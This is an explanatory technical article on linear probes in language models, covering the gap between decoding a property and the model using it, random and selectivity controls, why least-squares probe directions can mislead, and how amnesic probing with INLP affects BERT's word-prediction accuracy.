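# Linear probe directions as readouts and as causal drivers, and why removing one can raise a model's accuracy

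## What a probe observes and what an intervention tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to learn what information they carry. The fitted probe defines a direction in activation space that separates, for example, nouns from verbs or true statements from false ones. A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Researchers often test whether it does by deleting the direction while the network runs and measuring how its behaviour changes.

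Removing information from a network should lower its accuracy if the network relied on that information and leave it unchanged otherwise, but sometimes accuracy rises slightly. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained probes on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The probes recognised whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The study then deleted the directions that such probes found, 36 in all, until a newly trained probe did hardly better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose from 94.00% to 94.21%. Doing the same for the ends of phrases instead raised it to 94.32%.

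Gains of this size are easy to dismiss, and their cause is unclear. The deleted directions may have harmed the model's performance, or the deletion may have changed something other than phrase information. We can't tell which from the probe's accuracy.

### Hidden states, logits and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector after any given layer is therefore the initial token vector plus the updates from all the layers so far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains. The vector of activations for one token at one layer is called the hidden state, h. In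 Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it has 8,192 entries.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest rival logit, so an answer is right when its margin is positive. Because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, an edit that shifts every margin a little changes accuracy only through the examples whose margins were close to zero. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

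To train a probe, researchers run the model over labelled examples, store the hidden states at one layer and keep the model's weights frozen. For a yes-or-no property, the probe learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and classifies each hidden state h by the sign of w·h + b. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector ŵ, the probe direction, and h·ŵ measures how far h extends along that direction. If the probe classifies new examples well, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

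### Removing a direction

Single-direction removal subtracts from the hidden state whatever part of it lies along the probe direction:

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The network then carries on from h' in place of h.

Suppose hidden states have two entries and the probe direction is the unit vector ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). An example with the property has hidden state h = (2, 1). Its dot product with ŵ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so its component along the probe direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting that leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). An example without the property has hidden state (1, −2). Its dot product with ŵ is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and removing its component along ŵ leaves (1.6, −1.2). Both edited states have a dot product of zero with ŵ, so the original probe gives them the same score, b.

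The two points still differ, because they lie at distances 1 and 2 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). If examples with and without the property also tend to differ in that remaining coordinate, a newly trained probe will separate them again. Removing one direction may not achieve erasure, the stronger condition that no newly trained linear probe can predict the property better than chance.

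### Decodable, used, useful

People who say that a model "represents" a property may mean any of three things:

- A probe can decode the property from the hidden states.
- The model uses the property, in the sense that its behaviour depends on it.
- Using the property helps, so that the model would do its task worse without it.

Whether a property can be decoded depends on the hidden states and the researcher's classifier. Whether the model uses the property depends on what the later layers compute, and whether that use helps also depends on which answers are correct. A model can use a property in a way that makes it less accurate, in which case removing the property would raise its accuracy.

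A direction is a readout if a probe can decode a property from it, whether or not the model uses it, and a driver if changing it alters the model's behaviour. A direction can be both. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found the two mixed together in one truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. They broke the hidden states into many component features and removed some of them. Removing features that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing equally large sets that mainly affected the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

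Evidence that a model uses a direction does not establish whether the direction helps or hurts its accuracy. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a small language model does worse than chance at choosing between names. A probe could decode whether a name had appeared before, so the paper considers whether the direction encoding this information caused the poor performance. If it did, removing more of the direction should have improved the model's choices. Instead, removing more of it made them steadily worse, while removing random directions left them about the same. The direction therefore affected the model's choices and improved them at that stage of training.

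### Two results that separated decoding from use

Researchers had often taken high probe accuracy as a sign of what a model relied on. Two studies made that step hard to defend.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how well a probe can do on labels that mean nothing. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and with part-of-speech tagging. For their control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap of 26.0 points the probe's selectivity. For a probe with one hidden layer of its own the gap was only 4.5 points, a good reason to prefer linear probes. (Later work also uses "selectivity" for something else: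 Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, apply it to a removal that leaves other properties untouched.)

Hewitt and Liang attributed success on the control task to the probe's own capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this. The random tags depend on word identity, which hidden states encode, so the hidden states may explain some of the success. On either account, being able to decode a property from hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. A linear probe recovered most of the tags from ELMo, which cannot have been using them because the experimenters invented them after ELMo was trained.

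*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this method to probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. A state's position in the chain partly predicts whether it will help, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed that control.

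Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, approached the question from the side of the model. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense was constant, so it could not help to distinguish the answers. They then probed the encoders for tense on separate sentences. In one typical encoder the probe reached 82.79%, against 82.93% for an encoder that had trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and 50% for guessing. (Their probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, not a linear one.)

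Much of this tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and her co-authors started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Both were still above chance and, more importantly, still close to each other. In another experiment, with artificial strings, the researchers inserted a letter at random into half of the training strings. The letter had no bearing on the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, which shows that a network can encode information its task does not require.

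### Necessity and sufficiency

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. In a necessity test, they remove the information and check whether the behaviour persists. In a sufficiency test, they change the hidden state along a direction, usually by adding a multiple of that direction, and check whether this is enough to change the behaviour.

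Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both a probe and an intervention on Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered 42 out of 100 awkward requests with a clarifying question. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reply predicted these cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Some of that accuracy reflected the requests themselves, since a probe on a far smaller Llama model, which had not written the replies, reached 0.72. This was presumably because some requests were plainly more ambiguous than others.

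For the sufficiency test, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, which is similar to a probe direction, and added multiples of it at layer 40 while the model answered 50 new requests. With nothing added, the model asked a clarifying question 40% of the time. The strongest push towards questions raised this to 86%, the strongest push away from them reduced it to zero, and weaker pushes gave rates in between, in order. For the necessity test, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at all 80 layers, because later layers can otherwise restore it. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. By both tests the direction is a driver, though the model still asks some clarifying questions without it. The requests have no correct answers, so these tests can't determine whether the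 direction helps the model.

Adding a direction and removing it can give different results. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not fully erase language identity, so the models evidently represented language in other ways too. The direction that best detects a property also may not be the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

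*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a direction may bypass the computation that would normally have produced it, so a successful addition shows what the direction can do in that context, but not what it ordinarily does. If removing a direction changes nothing, that does not prove the model wasn't using it, because, as Barez and colleagues note, redundant copies or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour.

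*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of how redundancy can make removing a probe's direction a poor test of whether a network needs a value. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe relies on the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y). Performance collapses if the later layers depend on the first entry and doesn't change if they depend on the second. The value is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network could have managed without it. Testing whether it needs the value requires erasing both copies.

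### Why each test needs a random control

Any edit to a hidden state can disturb a network, whatever its target. A random control measures this disturbance by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. The control matters most when many directions are removed. To erase grammatical dependency labels from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from hidden states with 768 entries. Removing 738 random directions lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, so most of the drop after the real erasure would have happened with random directions too.

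The control is just as informative when few directions are removed, for the opposite reason. *ORION* (2026) describes a transformer whose final layer contained an eight-dimensional subspace from which a probe could recover the state of a computation. Removing this subspace did not reduce the model's accuracy on a task where it got 88.2% of answers exactly right. Removing eight random dimensions reduced accuracy by half a percentage point, and removing the eight along which the hidden states varied most reduced it by 15 points. The layer was therefore sensitive to removal, but the probe's subspace mattered no more than a random one. This is the result we would expect from a necessity test if the subspace were only a readout, subject to the caveat about redundancy.

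The last of those comparisons also shows that random directions can be too weak a control. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction will usually miss the high-variance ones. Jiang therefore added random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as along the probe direction. In one of Jiang's models, however, the hidden states varied no more along the probe direction than along an ordinary random one. Removing the probe direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but this isn't evidence that the model didn't use it, because there was so little variation to remove.

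A sufficiency test needs a control because a hard enough push in any direction may change what a model does. Jalal-Kamali compared the removal with a random direction, which left 19 and 23 clarifying questions where there had been 21 and 23, but made no such comparison for the addition. The orderly response to pushes of different sign and strength makes an arbitrary disturbance an unlikely explanation there, without quite excluding it. *SteerCheck* (2026) proposes three comparisons for such cases, each of which preserves more of the original direction's character:

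- a random direction of the same length;
- a random direction within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most;
- a direction built from the same pairs of examples, after flipping at random which member of each pair counts as positive.

When an intervention has no effect, the experiment also needs a positive control. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests whether models that steer embodied agents use a decoded signal of unwanted rotation when they choose a turn. It adds and removes the signal's direction and compares the effects with those of 20 random directions. It also adds a direction that encodes where the target is, to check that an edit at that point in the network can change the turn at all.

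## How training a probe selects its direction

Training a linear probe uses hidden states and labels, and never runs the layers after the probed one. Two networks with identical hidden states at some layer would therefore get the same probe there, even if only one network's later layers used the labelled property. The probe direction depends only on how the hidden states vary and how they vary together with the label.

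In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how much the features that feed a probe overlap with those that drive the model's output. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, they traced which internal features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. Deleting the features that fed only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted tokens. Deleting the features that fed only the next token changed every token and moved the score by 0.7. Some of this separation arises because both groups exclude features that fed both the probe and the next token. Deleting those shared features changed 38% of tokens. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where deleting the probe-only features changed 25% of tokens.

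### The least-squares direction

The simplest case is a probe that predicts a number by least squares. Let y be the target, such as a birth year, or a yes-or-no property coded as +1 and −1. Subtract the averages from both h and y, so that the probe needs no offset. The probe predicts w·h, and training chooses the w that minimises the average squared error over the training examples:

E[(w·h − y)²] = w·Σw − 2w·c + E[y²]

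Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The vector c holds the covariance of each activation with the target. The derivative with respect to w is zero when Σw = c, so if Σ has an inverse,

w = Σ⁻¹c

Used alone, c would weight each activation by its own relationship with the target. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also accounts for how the activations relate to each other, which can give a large weight to an activation that has no relationship with the target.

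### A coordinate that carries only noise

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is y + n and the second is n, where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and n is independent noise with mean zero and variance s². The second coordinate contains no information about y. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (1 + s², s²) and (s², s²), and c = (1, 0). The solution is

w = Σ⁻¹c = (1, −1)

Multiplying back confirms it: the first row gives (1 + s²) − s² = 1 and the second gives s² − s² = 0.

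This probe computes (y + n) − n = y, so it is always correct. It puts half its weight on the second coordinate, n, which carries no information about y by itself, because subtracting n removes the noise from the first coordinate. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of the first coordinate alone matches y only 69% of the time.

The best probe is (1, −1) whether the later layers of the network use only the first coordinate, only the second, or the difference between them.

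Statisticians call a variable like the second coordinate a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease may still need to give age some weight to correct each blood pressure reading for it.

The weights also change when the noise changes, even if y affects the hidden state as before. If the noise enters the first coordinate twice as strongly, so that h = (y + 2n, n), the best probe is (1, −2). If it enters the second coordinate twice as strongly, so that h = (y + n, 2n), the best probe is (1, −0.5). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that, for linear models in general, rotating the noise direction while the signal stays fixed rotates the weight vector, because the weights have to cancel the noise.

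### Decoding weights and encoding patterns

The two-coordinate example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined one sensor that picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier gives both sensors equally strong weights. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives a sensor that carries no information about the class twice the weight of the informative one. They worried that a surgeon, for example, might use classifier weights to decide where to cut.

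Their remedy was to distinguish between two vectors. A *filter* specifies how to combine measurements to recover a signal. A *pattern* specifies how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Probe weights are a filter. When there is only one signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to scale:

a ∝ Σw

In the two-coordinate example, Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that y appears only in the first coordinate. For any least-squares probe, Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹c = c, so the pattern is c, the covariance of each activation with the target. When the target is a yes-or-no property, c points along the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, so we can find the pattern's direction by subtracting one average from the other, without training a probe.

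Haufe and colleagues measured how far apart the two vectors can be. They simulated 64 sensors whose recordings were 10% signal, 60% a distracting source and 30% other noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unregularised classifier had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the patterns computed from classifiers' weights reached at least 0.96. The classifiers also put large weights on a group of sensors where the signal was absent, because these weights were needed to cancel the distracting source. The weights were consistent across datasets, so a significance test would have found them significant.

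Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same contrast inside image-recognition networks. They made controlled changes to images, such as adding a timestamp to pictures of skin lesions, and used the resulting change in activations as the true direction of the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the difference of class means was closer to this direction than a classifier's weights were. The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

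A pattern can still mislead, because it includes anything that tends to accompany the label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how much these accompanying features can contribute to a probe's accuracy. They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from an image network's activations. For each object, they then gathered images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a new probe to detect those images. Although the new probes were trained without any images of the object, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

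A pattern also doesn't show what the later layers read. A layer that uses y is subject to the same noise as the probe. If it computes the first coordinate minus the second, it reads exactly the probe's direction, and the filter is a better guide to its behaviour than the pattern. If it reads only the first coordinate, the pattern is the better guide. The hidden states have the same statistics in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

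### Logistic regression and the difference of class means

Researchers usually fit probes for yes-or-no properties by logistic regression, which models the probability of a "yes" instead of minimising squared error. The result is often similar. Suppose the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means μ₁ and μ₀ but the same covariance matrix Σ_W. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that the logistic weights then satisfy

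w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This direction is the same as the least-squares probe's, because replacing the overall covariance with the covariance within each class only rescales the weights. Logistic regression therefore cancels noise in the same way, and its direction generally differs from the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀.

Real probes can deviate from this formula when hidden states have thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred training examples. With so many dimensions, some plane usually separates the two classes perfectly. Scaling up the weights then always improves the fit, so without a penalty on large weights they keep growing and only their direction can converge. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each probe on 100 examples and found that all 148 training sets were perfectly separable. They note that the direction then depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts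 the weights. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, while the Adam optimiser gives significantly different solutions. The same hidden states and labels could therefore give different probe directions.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared how directions found by logistic regression and by difference of means affect a model's output. The study fitted both kinds of direction to true and false statements, then added them to the hidden states of Meta's Llama 2 models while the models judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct. It scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the confidence it normally had in true ones, or the reverse.

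With both directions fitted to statements about cities in the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false, while the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. Both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap in scores mostly disappeared. The logistic direction scored 0.55 and 0.99, and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

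The length of the added vector may explain part of the gap in the smaller model. The study scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true one. The difference-of-means vector must then be as long as the distance between the two averages, while a logistic probe's vector only has to cover the part of that distance that lies along the probe direction, which is shorter.

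*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this problem by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which it measures as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. The study examines a family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. Increasing λ reduces the adjustment for covariance, and when λ is very large only the difference of means remains. Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes in the family ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time. The difference of means managed 60–89%.

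On truthfulness, the order was reversed when the directions were used to change the models' behaviour. Pushing the models along a probe direction trained near the best setting for probing shifted them towards true answers only 21–64% as much as pushing them along the difference of means. On sentiment, the best probe direction worked about as well as the difference of means. The study attributes most of this exception to fitting and testing the directions on different texts.

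The geometry suggests why pushing along the directions of good probes had weak effects. The cosine of the angle between the probe-like directions and the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of each push was perpendicular to the difference of means. A simple model in which only the parallel part has any effect predicted where in the family the strongest effects would lie, in all six combinations of language model and concept. For sentiment in two of the three language models, however, directions partway along the family had more effect than this simple model predicted, so the perpendicular part sometimes contributes too.

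### Directions that barely vary

Cancelling noise makes a probe more accurate, though it can make the probe's weights harder to interpret. Least squares can also put large weights on directions along which the hidden states hardly vary, even when this doesn't improve accuracy.

This is easiest to see along the principal components of the hidden states, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. In these axes the covariance matrix Σ is diagonal, so the least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight on each component is its covariance with the target divided by its variance.

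Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Write zⱼ for the coordinate of example j along one component and N for the number of examples. The ridge weight for that component minimises

Σⱼ(wzⱼ − yⱼ)² + λw²

where Σⱼ denotes a sum over the examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σⱼzⱼyⱼ / (Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/N)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares.

Even if a component has no true relationship with the target, their covariance in a sample of N examples will differ from zero by chance, typically by about σσ_y/√N, where σ is the component's standard deviation and σ_y is the target's. Dividing by the component's variance, σ², gives a typical weight of σ_y/(σ√N), which grows without bound as σ approaches zero.

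Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An informative component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. An irrelevant component has a standard deviation of 0.001, so its variance is 0.000001. Its chance covariance with the target is about 0.00001, which gives it a weight of about 10. The irrelevant component moves the probe's predictions by only about 0.01, because it varies so little. But ŵ depends on the relative size of the weights, so it points almost entirely along the irrelevant component, even though the probe's accuracy comes from the informative one.

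A ridge penalty of λ = 100 adds λ/N = 0.01 to both variances. This reduces the irrelevant weight from 10 to about 0.001 and leaves the informative one at 0.495. The probe's direction changes greatly, but its accuracy may not change noticeably. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty setting of a probe for hallucinations (false statements by a language model) by a factor of 10,000. The probe's score for separating the two classes changed by at most 0.8%.

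The penalty also makes the probe cancel less of the noise. In the two-coordinate example, the ridge weights are proportional to (s² + λ/N, −s²). If the noise variance s² and λ/N are both 4, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.5), and the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. As λ grows further, the direction approaches the pattern, (1, 0), and accuracy approaches 69%.

A moderate penalty therefore leaves some weight on the coordinate that carries only noise. This is why Haufe and colleagues warn that regularisation does not make a filter interpretable. In their simulation, the best regularised classifier's weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.76, better than 0.44 but well below the 0.96 they obtained by converting weights to patterns.

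### Testing regularised probes by intervention

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, asked whether regularisation also brings a probe closer to a direction that the network uses. They compared ordinary least squares, ridge regression with a range of penalties, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction or subspace by optimising the effect of interventions instead of decoding accuracy. They used DAS as the reference for a causally effective direction.

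Their first network was a toy transformer with four layers and hidden states of 64 entries that had learned to predict sequences from a process that moves between three hidden conditions and emits symbols. Predicting the next symbol well requires a belief, meaning a probability for each condition given the symbols so far. The researchers could calculate exactly both the correct belief and the correct prediction for any belief. The probe predicted the belief from the network's hidden state. To test it, they shifted the hidden state until the probe's output matched a new belief, then compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for that belief.

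The other network was Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with hidden states of 4,096 entries. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade of birth, and fitted probes at layer 8 to predict the person's birth year. To test a direction, they took the hidden states for two people and replaced the first person's component along that direction with the second person's. If the model used the direction for birth year, its predicted decade for the first person should have moved to the second person's.

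The table compares the methods on two kinds of error. Probe loss is the mean squared error in decoding the target. Intervention loss is the mean squared error between the network's output after the intervention and the output it should have produced. The table uses the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
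|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, least squares decoded the target best and did worst under intervention. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7 (a typical error of 3.7 decades), the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression reduced the typical error to 2.7 decades, close to the 2.5 that DAS achieved by optimising for this outcome directly.

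The angles are striking because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within 3° of perpendicular. The least-squares direction on Llama-2-7B was nearly unrelated to the DAS direction, while the ridge direction was much closer to it than chance would allow. (For the toy transformer, where a belief has two degrees of freedom, the figures compare planes and give the larger of the two angles between them.)

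Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in only one of the networks. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama-2-7B prompts, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting and 0.38 on the held-out ones. The ridge probe's loss was nearly the same on both, at 0.27 and 0.28. In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe still decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, but intervening with it still had no effect.

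Sampling noise cannot fully explain the toy result. The main analysis used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so it had no chance covariances from sampling. Even so, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not say where that component's covariance with the belief came from, but dividing by such a small variance would inflate any covariance.

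Components that do nothing individually might have an effect in combination, so they ran DAS on Llama-2-7B again, restricted to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. It found no direction that changed the predicted decade. These components held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the search did not cover the whole probe. The same test on the toy transformer covered more than 99.9% of the squared weight and also found no such direction.

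The best ridge direction on Llama-2-7B had a variance of 3.8. The model's top principal component had a variance of 25,570, but the probe gave it little weight, so ridge regression was not simply picking the directions with the most variance. A high-variance component can get little weight because the ridge formula gives none to a component that has no covariance with the target, however much it varies.

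As the regularisation penalty increased, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell to a minimum and then rose again. On Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction also turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. A likely reason for the reversal is that a very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the components' covariances with birth year, so a component with very high variance can get a large weight even if its correlation with birth year is slight. On the toy transformer, intervention loss also rose, but the angle to the DAS direction did not grow.

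The ridge results depend on using interventions to choose the penalty. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes for decoding alone, then kept the one that worked best as an intervention. Because they only selected among these probes, training for decoding must have produced the direction close to the DAS one. But choosing the penalty by decoding accuracy, as is common, could give a different probe.

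Emneby and colleagues say explicitly that regularisation does not guarantee a direction the model uses. Their mathematical argument shows only that unregularised least squares is prone to a particular failure, which ridge regression removes. They found that the best ridge probes were effective in experiments on two networks, only one of them a language model, and in the language model the intervention loss fell by only about half. The theory also covers only regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes in practice are classifiers.

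## Amnesic probing of BERT: the method and its results

After an intervention along a single probe direction, later layers may still use information about the property from elsewhere in the hidden state. Amnesic probing is meant to rule this out by erasing the property, so that no linear probe can recover it, and then measuring how well the model does its own task. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method with experiments on BERT, a 2018 Google model that is tiny by current standards. They found small rises in accuracy after erasing information about phrase boundaries.

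### How INLP erases a property

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed it to stop classifiers from basing decisions on attributes such as gender or race. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that the probe's weights map to zero. For a yes-or-no property, this is single-direction removal.
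3. Train a new probe on the projected hidden states and project out its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a probe came within one percentage point of that on held-out data.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the probes from different rounds are orthogonal to each other. For a yes-or-no property, n rounds are therefore equivalent to a single projection:

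h' = h − (h·ŵ₁)ŵ₁ − … − (h·ŵₙ)ŵₙ

A probe for a property with k classes has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions.

The earlier example with hidden states (y + n, n) shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. The first probe direction is proportional to (1, −1), and it decodes y perfectly. Removing it leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2), which still contains some of y, mixed with more noise. If n has a standard deviation of 2, a second probe can decode y with about 60% accuracy, using the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction too leaves (0, 0), so INLP has erased both y and n, even though n is unrelated to y.

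Removing a property from real word vectors can take many rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to GloVe vectors. Before any removal, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. Removing ten directions that earlier researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced this to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%, which is about chance. Even then, a small neural network could separate the words with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find.

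### Predicting words from BERT's last layer

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time:

- the word's dependency label, which gives its grammatical relation to another word (41 classes);
- its fine-grained part of speech (45 classes);
- its coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb (12 classes);
- its named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and so on (19 classes);
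- whether it starts a phrase (2 classes);
- whether it ends a phrase (2 classes).

They trained the probes on 100,000 words of English text annotated by linguists. In the main experiments, they erased each property from the hidden states of BERT's last layer and had BERT predict words from what was left.

In slides for a 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues give a reason to start with the last hidden state. The model only multiplies that state by a matrix to get its word scores, so no later layers can recover the property from non-linear traces that INLP missed.

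The experiments had two settings. In the unmasked setting, BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. Its accuracy is 94%, and the test is largely whether the hidden state still identifies a word BERT has already seen. In the masked setting, a special token replaces the word, so BERT has to infer it from the context, and its accuracy is about 57%. BERT was trained to predict masked words, but researchers usually probe unmasked ones.

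Besides accuracy, the study reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between BERT's predictions before and after erasure. If p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of word v before and after, the divergence is

D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. It also registers changes that leave the top prediction the same, which accuracy misses.

### The random control and the selectivity control

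If erasing a property does more damage than removing the same number of random directions, Elazar and colleagues conclude that the erased directions were important for predicting words.

For the opposite result, the first version of the paper, *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the property "is not significant" for the task, while the published version concludes only that there is no evidence that the model uses it. The weaker wording is safer, since a test can fail to detect a small effect.

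The selectivity control checks whether the erasure removed more than the property. It gives the erased labels back. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each hidden state, with one set of numbers for each label, such as "noun". They then retrained the word-prediction layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, INLP must have removed something else that BERT needed. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.)

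When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to intact hidden states and retrained, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original 94%. A full recovery should therefore reach about 97% or 98%, not just 94%.

### Results when BERT can see the word

The table gives the unmasked results, with accuracies in per cent. "Majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the property's most common class. The last four columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

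| Property | Majority | Probe | Directions removed | Original | Property erased | Random control | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
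| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

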